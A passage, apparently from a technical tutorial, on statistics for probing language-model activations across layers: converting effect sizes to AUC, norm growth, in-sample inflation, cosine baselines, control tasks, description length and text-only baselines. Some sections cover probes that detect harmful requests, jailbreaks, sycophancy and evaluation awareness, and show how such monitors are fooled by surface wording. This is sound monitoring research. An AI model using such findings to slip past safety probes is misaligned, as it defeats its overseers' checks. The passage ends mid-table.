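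The conversion to AUC takes one step. Draw a random positive score and a random negative one. If both groups are normal, the difference between the two scores is also normal, with mean $m_1 - m_0$ and variance $s_1^2 + s_0^2 = 2s_{\text{pooled}}^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{2}\, s_{\text{pooled}}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

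where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For accuracy, the best threshold when the two spreads are equal is the midpoint between the means. Each mean is then $d/2$ standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe gets a fraction $\Phi(d/2)$ of each class right. This is the best possible balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| d | AUC | Best balanced accuracy |
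|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Accuracy can fall even when the classes remain equally well separated. If d is 2 and every test score shifts up by one standard deviation, perhaps because the test texts are longer, balanced accuracy drops from 0.84 to 0.74 while d and AUC stay the same. Plain accuracy also depends on the class balance. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), only 12 of 85 model outputs belonged to one class, so a probe that always chose the other class would be 86% accurate.

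The conversion from d to AUC fails when the scores are far from normal. Suppose a tenth of the positive examples score 10 standard deviations higher than the rest, and the rest have the same score distribution as the negatives. Then d is 0.43, which the formula converts to an AUC of 0.62, but the true AUC is 0.55. A histogram of the scores at a few layers is enough to catch this.

### Raw distances and growing norms

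Suppose the class means at layer 5 are 2 units apart and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. At layer 25, the gap is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. A plot of raw distance shows a tenfold increase, but d, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 2 at both layers, and a probe does equally well at both.

Activations get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms in the squared length average out to zero, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. Actual growth varies too much between models for a standard correction. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 across the layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

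Raw distance and probe accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) compared idiomatic with conventional sentences. In Gemma-3-1B, the Euclidean distance between the two categories rose with depth, peaked at layer 25 and dropped sharply at the output, while probe accuracy was highest at the input, at 0.85, and generally declined from there.

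Dividing a projection by the layer's mean activation norm partly corrects for the growth of activations with depth. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows a trait through successive generations of models, reports that the mean projection onto the trait's direction rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 27. As a share of the norm, the projection rose from 0.19 at layer 8 to 0.33 at layer 14, reached 0.42 by layer 16 and was no higher at layer 24. Most of the increase in the raw projection therefore came from growth in the norm, and the increase relative to the norm ended by the middle of the model.

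A share of the norm is still not an effect size, because it can shrink without the classes becoming any harder to tell apart. This happens when all activations at a layer contain the same long vector, which raises the norm. Dividing by the within-class spread along the direction, as d does, avoids this problem.

### In-sample inflation

Researchers must measure d on examples that they did not use to find the direction. Take 4,096 dimensions of independent noise with standard deviation 1, and 100 examples per class with meaningless labels. Each coordinate of a class mean has variance 1/100, so each coordinate of the difference of means has variance 2/100. Summed over all the coordinates, the squared length of the difference is about $4096 \times 2/100 = 82$, which makes it 9 units long. Along its own direction, the gap between the two training means is exactly this length, while the spread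 within each class is still about 1. With $p$ dimensions and $n$ examples per class,

$$d_{\text{in-sample}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{100}} \approx 9.$$

Pure noise thus gives near-perfect separation on the training examples. On new examples the expected d is zero.

Held-out data can also understate an effect. Suppose the true class means in this example are 2 standard deviations apart. The estimated direction is the true difference plus 9 units of noise, so noise mostly determines where it points. Its in-sample d is about 9.3 and its held-out d is about 0.43, while the true direction would give a d of 2. More training examples would raise the held-out d, so two studies of the same layer can report different effects if they use different amounts of data.

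Real activations have correlated coordinates, which reduces the inflation. The same argument then holds with $p$ replaced by an effective number of dimensions:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} \Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

$p_{\text{eff}}$ equals $p$ when all directions vary equally and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. It can differ between layers. If $p_{\text{eff}}$ were 400 at layer 5 and 40 at layer 20, then with 100 examples per class, noise would give an in-sample d of 2.8 at layer 5 and 0.9 at layer 20. Noise alone can therefore produce a peak in an in-sample profile.

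### A worked profile

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, report standardized effects at every layer of five models. They corrupted maths word problems with typos, wrong homophones and other surface errors. For each problem and layer, they averaged the activations over tokens and used one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted versions as the score. The effect size d compares the scores of problems that the model got wrong after corruption with those of problems that it still got right. They did not fit a direction, so in-sample inflation is not a concern.

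In Phi-3.5, a model with 32 layers, d was near zero in the early layers for most types of error. A difference developed at layers 20 to 27 and peaked at layers 28 to 32. The table also lists the AUC and accuracy given by the formulas for normal distributions. These values are approximate, since a divergence can't be negative and its distribution is probably skewed.

| Layers of Phi-3.5 | d | Implied AUC | Implied best balanced accuracy |
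|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14, most error types | about 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 28–32, most error types | 0.4–0.6 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.58–0.62 |
| 28–32, homophones | about 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The rise is clear, but the effect is modest even at its peak, where predictions of which problems the model will fail, based on the divergence, would be right about 60% of the time. A plot of d alone, with its axis scaled to fit the curve, would not make this obvious.

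### Ceiling effects

Once a probe separates the classes almost perfectly, accuracy and AUC have no room to rise, so their curves can stay flat across layers even when d changes a lot. With 30 examples per class, there are 900 pairs of one positive and one negative. At a d of 4, the probe will rank about two of these pairs in the wrong order on average, and at a d of 5, about 0.2. Above that, the AUC will nearly always be exactly 1.00.

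Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LLM Persona Unlearning* when choosing a layer at which to train a persona, such as sycophancy, out of a model. They computed a direction at each layer from two sets of answers to the same questions, one expressing the persona and the other a desirable alternative. They then put either a persona instruction or an alternative one before each of 30 questions and projected the activation at the last prompt token onto that layer's direction. Many layers of their Llama and Qwen models had an AUC of 1, so they ranked layers by d and used AUC only to break ties.

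For the hallucinating persona in Gemma-4-12B, d was 9.07 at layer 42, probably because the standard deviation in the denominator was small. All 30 persona prompts contained the same instruction, so the standard deviation reflects only variation between questions. With many different instructions in each class, the spread would be larger and d smaller. In-sample inflation is an unlikely explanation, because the direction came from answer tokens and from instructions with different wording. The normal formula converts 9.07 to one misordered pair in 14 billion, but 60 activations are too few to check that rate.

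A small standard deviation can produce a very large d in any setting. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a d of 10.98 for the effect of adding examples to a prompt. The mean scores were 0.525 and 0.866, so the pooled standard deviation was only about 0.03. Reporting the difference in means and the standard deviation alongside d makes such cases easy to recognize.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found a ceiling in probe accuracy across training rather than across layers. Median accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the last. The median margin, which measures how far apart a probe places the classes, rose from 13.8 to 16.5, then fell to 14.8.

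In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) proposes measuring saturated probes by how much random noise it takes to bring their accuracy below 60%. The paper tests this on released training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using probes that distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. Between training steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy rose only from 0.942 to 0.953, while the average noise tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7. At the end, probes on late layers tolerated seven times as much noise as probes on early layers.

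Both trends mostly reflect activation size. In the earlier example, a layer with a gap of 2 and a spread of 1 reaches 60% accuracy when the added noise has a standard deviation of 3.8. A layer with a gap of 20 and a spread of 10 reaches the same accuracy when the standard deviation is 38, although d is 2 at both layers. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation coordinate grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer to the same size, the ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2 and the change over training disappeared.

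Comparisons at a fixed layer are more reliable. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the model on fables, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. After rescaling, the copy trained on moral statements tolerated less noise (1.37) than the other two (1.75 and 1.87). But the 95% interval for its difference from the fable copy runs from 0.01 to 0.91, and Reblitz-Richardson did only one training run per text.

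### Behavioural change under intervention

A researcher can also plot how much intervening at each layer changes the model's behaviour. A large d does not guarantee a large effect on behaviour. Li and colleagues took the six layers with the largest d and subtracted twice the persona direction from the activations at one layer at a time. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the persona. At Gemma's layer 42, where d was 9.07, the hallucination score fell only from 96.8 to 95.3. At layer 33, the same procedure lowered the score for the impolite persona from 100 to 57.8.

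The size of the intervention must be comparable between layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) re-examined an experiment that added a vector of length 5 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The median activation there had a length of 2.46, so the added vector was about twice as long as the activation. At a layer where activations have a length of 50, the same vector would be a tenth as long. One solution is to scale the intervention to the typical activation length at each layer. Li and colleagues instead scaled it to the distance between the class means at that layer. Both choices are reasonable, but they can rank layers differently.

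Behavioural scores have floors and ceilings too. Gemma's score for the evil persona was 26.7 before the intervention, so it could not have fallen by 40 points at any layer.

### Cosine similarity between directions

Cosine similarity compares two directions, for example the truth direction at layers 10 and 11, or the same direction in two copies of a model. It ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so growing norms do not affect it directly.

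If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $p$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/p$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{p}$. That is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024. By this standard, even a cosine of 0.1 looks like strong evidence of a relationship.

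Real activations need a higher baseline because they vary mostly along a few common directions. Two differences of means that contain only sampling noise will both tend to point along those directions. Their cosine has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{p_{\text{eff}}}$, where $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the same effective number of dimensions as before. If $p_{\text{eff}}$ is 40, the standard deviation is about 0.16. Some control alignments in work on subliminal learning are about 0.1, several times higher than $1/\sqrt{p}$ predicts.

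A shared reference group raises the baseline further. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral mean $c$ from two other means, $a$ and $b$, and all three are independent noise of equal size. The dot product $(a-c)\cdot(b-c)$ then averages $\lVert c \rVert^2$, while each difference has a squared length of $2\lVert c \rVert^2$, so the expected cosine is 0.5 even though $a$ and $b$ are independent. Computing the two differences with separate halves of the neutral examples removes this effect.

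An empirical baseline comes from repeating the whole procedure, including any shared reference, with shuffled labels or an unrelated property. The cosine between two estimates of the *same* direction, made from separate halves of the data, is a useful upper reference. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) computed differences of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, and directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, which is far above what random directions would give but far below what two measurements of one direction should give.

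The cosine between two probe directions ignores how the activations vary, so it is a poor guide to whether the probes behave alike. For example, suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because the first coordinate dominates both. Nabi found that the cosine between the difference of means and the trained probe fell from above 0.95 in the earliest layers to about 0.75 near layer 15, while both had an AUC above 0.99 throughout. The correlation between two probes' scores directly measures how well they agree on examples.

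Uneven variation also helps random directions separate classes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tested ten random directions at one layer on 120 examples and found a mean AUC of 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102. The probe's AUC was 0.814. Random directions average an AUC of 0.5 however well they separate the classes, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4. The standard deviation is therefore more useful than the mean, and here it is about twice what sampling error alone would give if the classes were balanced. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) ran the same control at every layer of six models and found a much smaller spread, so the baseline depends on the model and data.

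### Uncertainty in a depth profile

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the standard error of d:

$$\text{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1 + n_0)}}.$$

With 30 examples per class and a d of 1, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 1.54, or from 0.63 to 0.86 in AUC. With 500 per class, the interval for d narrows to 0.87 to 1.13. The last term widens the interval for large effects. For a d of 9.07 with 30 examples per class, the interval is roughly 7.4 to 10.8, so the ranking of layers with d values this large could easily change with new questions.

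When examples come in matched pairs, some researchers divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the *differences*, as *StateSwap* (2026) does. If the correlation within pairs is $r$ and both groups have the same standard deviation, this paired version equals $d/\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. At a correlation of 0.9, an ordinary $d$ of 1 becomes 2.24. The two versions should not be plotted on the same axis, and only the ordinary $d$ converts to AUC by the formula above.

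The standard error also assumes independent examples. Sadeghi and Becker note that their truthfulness data contain about seven answers per question, so their intervals are too narrow. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.3, the variance would be $1 + 6 \times 0.3 = 2.8$ times as large and the interval 1.7 times as wide. The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random samples of whole questions, drawn with replacement.

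The spread of scores across cross-validation folds is an unreliable measure of uncertainty. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the five scores are not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ tends to understate the uncertainty. Small folds also make the scores noisy. If a test fold contains only two or three examples of the rare class, one mistake on them lowers balanced accuracy by 17 to 25 points. In *Falsehood and Impossibility*, where one class had only 12 examples, fold scores at the best layer ranged from 0.75 to 1.00.

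The errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the difference between two layers is more precise than their separate error bars suggest. If two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.02 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.009. The right method is to recompute both layers' AUCs on the same resampled examples and record the difference.

Such a test can detect differences too small to matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B beat layer 29 with p = 0.024, but their mean AUCs over 25 tasks were 0.838 and 0.836. Making many comparisons also produces occasional false positives. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared two shallower depths with the final layer on several measures, and one of the twelve intervals excluded zero, for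 a gain of 0.024 in AUC. If depth made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero 46% of the time.

Resampling can also measure how far the position of a peak might move. Noël applied it to the data behind a published claim that the best layer for detecting awareness of being tested shifts with model size. Across resamples, the best layer ranged over 26% of the stack for the median model and 83% for one model. The shift with model size may exist, but these data can't establish it. A layer chosen in a small pilot can also fail on more data, which is a separate problem from the bias that comes from picking the best layer. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the spread of attention rather than a probe. Layer 30 had the highest AUC, 0.675, in its pilot with 100 examples. With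 489 examples, layer 30 fell to 0.298, while layer 23 rose from 0.643 to 0.796.

Correlation between layers causes a different problem when a researcher treats layers as data points, for example to test whether layers with a higher probe score also respond more to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a partial correlation of 0.51 between linear readability and steering effect over 130 data points, after controlling for layer number, with a p-value below one in a billion. That p-value assumes the 130 points are independent. With 20 independent points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.03. Labiosa and colleagues resampled blocks of five adjacent layers to account for this, and estimate that a model's full stack of layers typically provides the equivalent of three to five independent observations.

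Probe results also vary with the random seed. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained probes to predict a language model's errors beyond what its output confidence reveals. On GPT-2, the correlation was 0.282 and varied by only 0.001 across 20 probe seeds. Choosing a different layer and protocol moved it by up to 0.011, so the variation across seeds greatly understated the uncertainty.

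Changing the seed that splits the data can matter more. Reblitz-Richardson used four splits to find when a probe for moral meaning in context first reached 70% accuracy during training. It was step 4,000 for two splits and step 7,000 for the other two, although the standard deviation of accuracy near the threshold was only 0.025. The layer at which a probe first reaches a threshold can vary in the same way. Neither kind of seed changes the language model, so measuring how much a profile varies between training runs requires training the model more than once.

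A narrow interval can also surround the wrong value. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Carmichael's probes gave consistently low correlations when trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens. With more than about 540,000 tokens, the correlations rose to the level of models where the signal was clearly present.

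## Checking that a probe reads more than surface cues

Suppose a probe at layer 12 separates harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98 on held-out prompts. The probe may have found a direction that represents harm, but it could also reach this score by memorizing which words go with which label, by detecting a phrase such as "Write a tutorial" that is common in the harmful examples, or by detecting that the model is less certain of its next token on harmful prompts. Held-out prompts from the same source share the same words, phrasing and correlations, so the test score alone can't distinguish these cases.

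### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They wanted to know whether such a probe finds grammatical information in the activations or learns the task from its own training labels. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed. If "dog" draws the tag "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data counts as an adverb. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They define

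$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers on top of its word representations, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from memorization.

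The two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at the first layer and helps the probe there. The whole gain in selectivity comes from accuracy on the control task falling by 6 points, so it does not establish that the second layer represents grammar better.

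Two later papers criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too simple and too unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for unseen words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains labels by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can recover word identity from the activations, not only on the probe's capacity.

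Researchers still use control tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the check on probe capacity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) both assign random tags to words, much as Hewitt and Liang did.

Researchers can also tailor the random labels to the cue they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run that answers directly. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks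 any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A simpler test is to shuffle the labels across all examples. No cue can then predict the labels of held-out examples, so a score above chance points to leakage between training and test data or a bug in the code. Passing this test does not rule out surface cues, because shuffling also breaks their link to the labels.

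### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. The measure is the number of bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, the message can be short.

In the *online code*, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. With $K$ classes and the labels divided into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

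$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_k(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block and $q_k$ gives the probabilities from the probe trained on all the blocks before block $k$.

For example, suppose there are 40 labels with two classes. The first 10 take 10 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on each of the next 10, those take 3.2 bits, and if it reaches 0.95 on each of the last 20, those take 1.5. The total is 14.7 bits, compared with 40 without a probe. A probe that needs many more examples to reach the same accuracy produces a longer code.

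The *variational code* instead charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the description length of the probe, and the second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

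Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a neural-network probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent and online code length in kilobits. Layer 0 is the word embeddings.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

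At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75% longer. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The random seed affected whether layer 1 or layer 2 was more accurate, but the code for layer 1 was consistently shorter.

The same method distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. On a second part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained model and 95.7% when the weights above the embeddings were random. The code lengths differed more, at 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

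The later control-task studies above compare ordinary scores instead of code lengths. A learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training examples, provides much of the benefit of the online code.

### Text-only baselines

Real labels, unlike random ones, can often be predicted from vocabulary. The standard check is to train a classifier on the text instead of the activations. Most studies use logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on words that appear in many of the texts. If this classifier matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

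The results depend heavily on the property being tested. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training). On sentiment, where word counts are a poor guide to phrases like "not bad", it reached only 0.83, while a probe transferred from another model reached 0.97.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports much smaller gaps between the activation probe and the text classifier for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier's AUC was 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probe's was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifier's.

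Comparing a probe only with chance can be misleading, because surface cues may account for much of its accuracy. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B for which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The probe at layer 11 was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10% for chance and 54.6% for TF-IDF, which uses only weighted word counts. TF-IDF therefore achieved about five sixths of the probe's margin over chance.

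The baseline should have as many training examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier's AUC for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836 with 500. The baseline also needs features that capture word order and formatting, because a probe can use these to beat single-word counts even if the model doesn't represent the property.

If the probe performs only as well as the text classifier, the result is ambiguous. The probe may be reading vocabulary, or it may be reading a real representation of the property on a dataset where vocabulary works just as well. Telling these apart requires texts in which the vocabulary cue appears without the property, or the property without the cue.

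### Phrasing and trigger words in harmful-request probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, built such texts for probes that detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on the final token's activation, mainly at the last layer, in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

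The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, but it classified only 20.6% of the altered versions as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the altered prompts, the probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless. The content was harmless in both versions, so the probe must have been responding to the wording.

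They also tested harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these.

There is strong evidence that the probes rely on surface cues, but weaker evidence about which cues. GPT-4o's paraphrases may have changed the style and vocabulary as well as the instructional phrasing. Some of the altered prompts are also odd, because Wang and colleagues asked for similar-sounding replacements and gave "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money".

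The models could still represent harm despite this failure, since the probes may have learned an easier distinction in the training data. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the original harmful prompts. But surface cues also work on those prompts, so this result doesn't establish that the models classify by meaning.

### New datasets, vocabularies and languages

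Researchers can also test the probe on data from a different source, where the suspected cue is absent or no longer matches the labels. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on others. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench and to 29.0% on HarmBench, and with one Gemma model it fell to 0.0%.

These numbers overstate the loss of information. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. A downward shift in all scores could bring accuracy to zero without changing the AUC.

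David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite an earlier study by Fomin in which testing on a dataset left out of training gave an AUC 8 to 16 points lower (out of 100) than ordinary cross-validation did. This loss is serious, but much smaller than the fall in accuracy suggests.

David and Fomin tested a partial remedy with the same leave-one-dataset-out method on 13 benchmarks. They followed the user's prompt with a request to classify it and read the activation at the end of the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points on average. Asking for "A" or "B", with no explanation of the labels, raised it by 3.6. The improvement therefore came from the classification format rather than from naming the property. They do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself.

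Researchers can also change the vocabulary within a single task, as with the rule probes trained on one set of words and tested on another. Translation usually changes more of the vocabulary, because two languages may share few words, but topic, length and dataset format can still carry over. The relevance probes of Bernardelle and colleagues agreed less well with human judges across languages than within one. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English prompts, so their results don't establish how harmful-request probes behave in other languages.

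Success on new data is more informative than failure, because a probe that transfers can't depend on a cue missing from that data. A probe may fail because it relied on such a cue, because it had too few training examples, or because the two datasets define the property differently.

### The model's confidence

Some cues are in the model's own state rather than in the text. A probe trained to detect the model's mistakes may read only the model's uncertainty, which the output probabilities already show. Carmichael's April 2026 study, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measures how much a probe adds to those probabilities.

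The probes predict the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Confidence is the highest probability that the model gives to any token. The procedure at each layer is as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts loss from confidence and the length of the activation vector.
2. Label a token positive if its loss is higher than this regression predicts.
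3. Train a linear probe on these labels.
4. On new tokens, convert the probe scores, losses, confidences and vector lengths to ranks. Remove from the score and loss ranks whatever a linear regression on the other two can predict, and correlate the remainders.

The result is a *partial correlation*. With confidence $c$ as the only control, the partial correlation between probe score $s$ and loss $\ell$ is

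$$\rho_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

For example, if score and loss correlate at 0.5 and each correlates with confidence at −0.6, their partial correlation controlling for confidence is $(0.5 - 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22$.

In GPT-2, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282. They removed an average of 57.7% of the raw correlation across 13 models, and 60.3% across 14 models in a revised version of the study.

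These controls still miss some of the information in the output. In the revised version, also controlling for the entropy of the output distribution lowered GPT-2's partial correlation from 0.289 to 0.211. A separate, stricter control used a small neural network to predict loss from the last layer's activations. This lowered the layer 8 probe's correlation from 0.288 to 0.140, so about half of the correlation came from information that the network could not recover from the last layer.

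A model that represents that it is likely to be wrong will often be less confident as a result, so controlling for confidence removes some of the signal the probe is meant to detect. The 57.7% figure therefore does not mean that more than half of the probe's signal was spurious. The partial correlation is useful for testing whether a monitor gains anything from reading activations, but it is too strict as a test of whether the model represents its own errors. The figure is also specific to next-token loss on Wikipedia text, so it can't be applied to probes for truth or harm.

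The practical gain was modest. When the GPT-2 probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 10% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 10.3% of all errors, compared with 8.1% for a random ranking. Carmichael also applied the probes in three larger models to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers. Among confident answers, the AUC for detecting the wrong ones was only 0.50 to 0.57.

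### A signal missing at every layer

Carmichael also applied the method to Pythia, a suite of eight open models trained with nearly the same recipe. In six of them, the best layer's partial correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38. In the other two, which have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, it was about 0.10. A third training run with that configuration, on data with duplicates removed, gave 0.100.

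Choosing a different layer did not help, because both models scored near 0.10 at every layer. More flexible probes did not help either. Two-layer neural networks with tuned settings reached 0.139 and 0.172 on test data. The remaining signal was real, since for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged −0.002.

The signal was present early in training, with a partial correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 steps in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The correlation fell below 0.15 around step 16,000, recovered briefly, and ended at 0.106. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it dipped similarly but recovered to 0.246. The larger model still ended up better at predicting text.

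The cause is less certain than the study's title implies. No Pythia size outside this pair has 24 layers or 16 heads, so comparing Pythia models can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Learning rate and batch size also vary with model size. If the two lowest scores had fallen on sizes at random, the chance of their landing on this pair would have been 1 in 28. Outside Pythia, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same numbers of layers and heads and the same vector length, but their partial correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. The outcome therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the configuration.

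### Running the checks at every layer

Surface cues are available from the start of the stack. Consider a probe on the average of a text's embeddings. If $f_t$ is the share of tokens in the text that are token $t$, and $e_t$ is that token's embedding, the score is

$$s = \sum_t f_t\,(w \cdot e_t) + b.$$

A linear probe on pooled layer 0 embeddings gives each token a fixed weight, $w \cdot e_t$, regardless of its context. If the embeddings contain no position information, as in most current models, the probe is exactly a word-count classifier, so its score is a text-only baseline. A probe on the last token can't count words at layer 0, but it may be able to after one layer of attention.

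Wang and colleagues compared layers in three models. Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy first on held-out prompts from the training datasets and then on AdvBench.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
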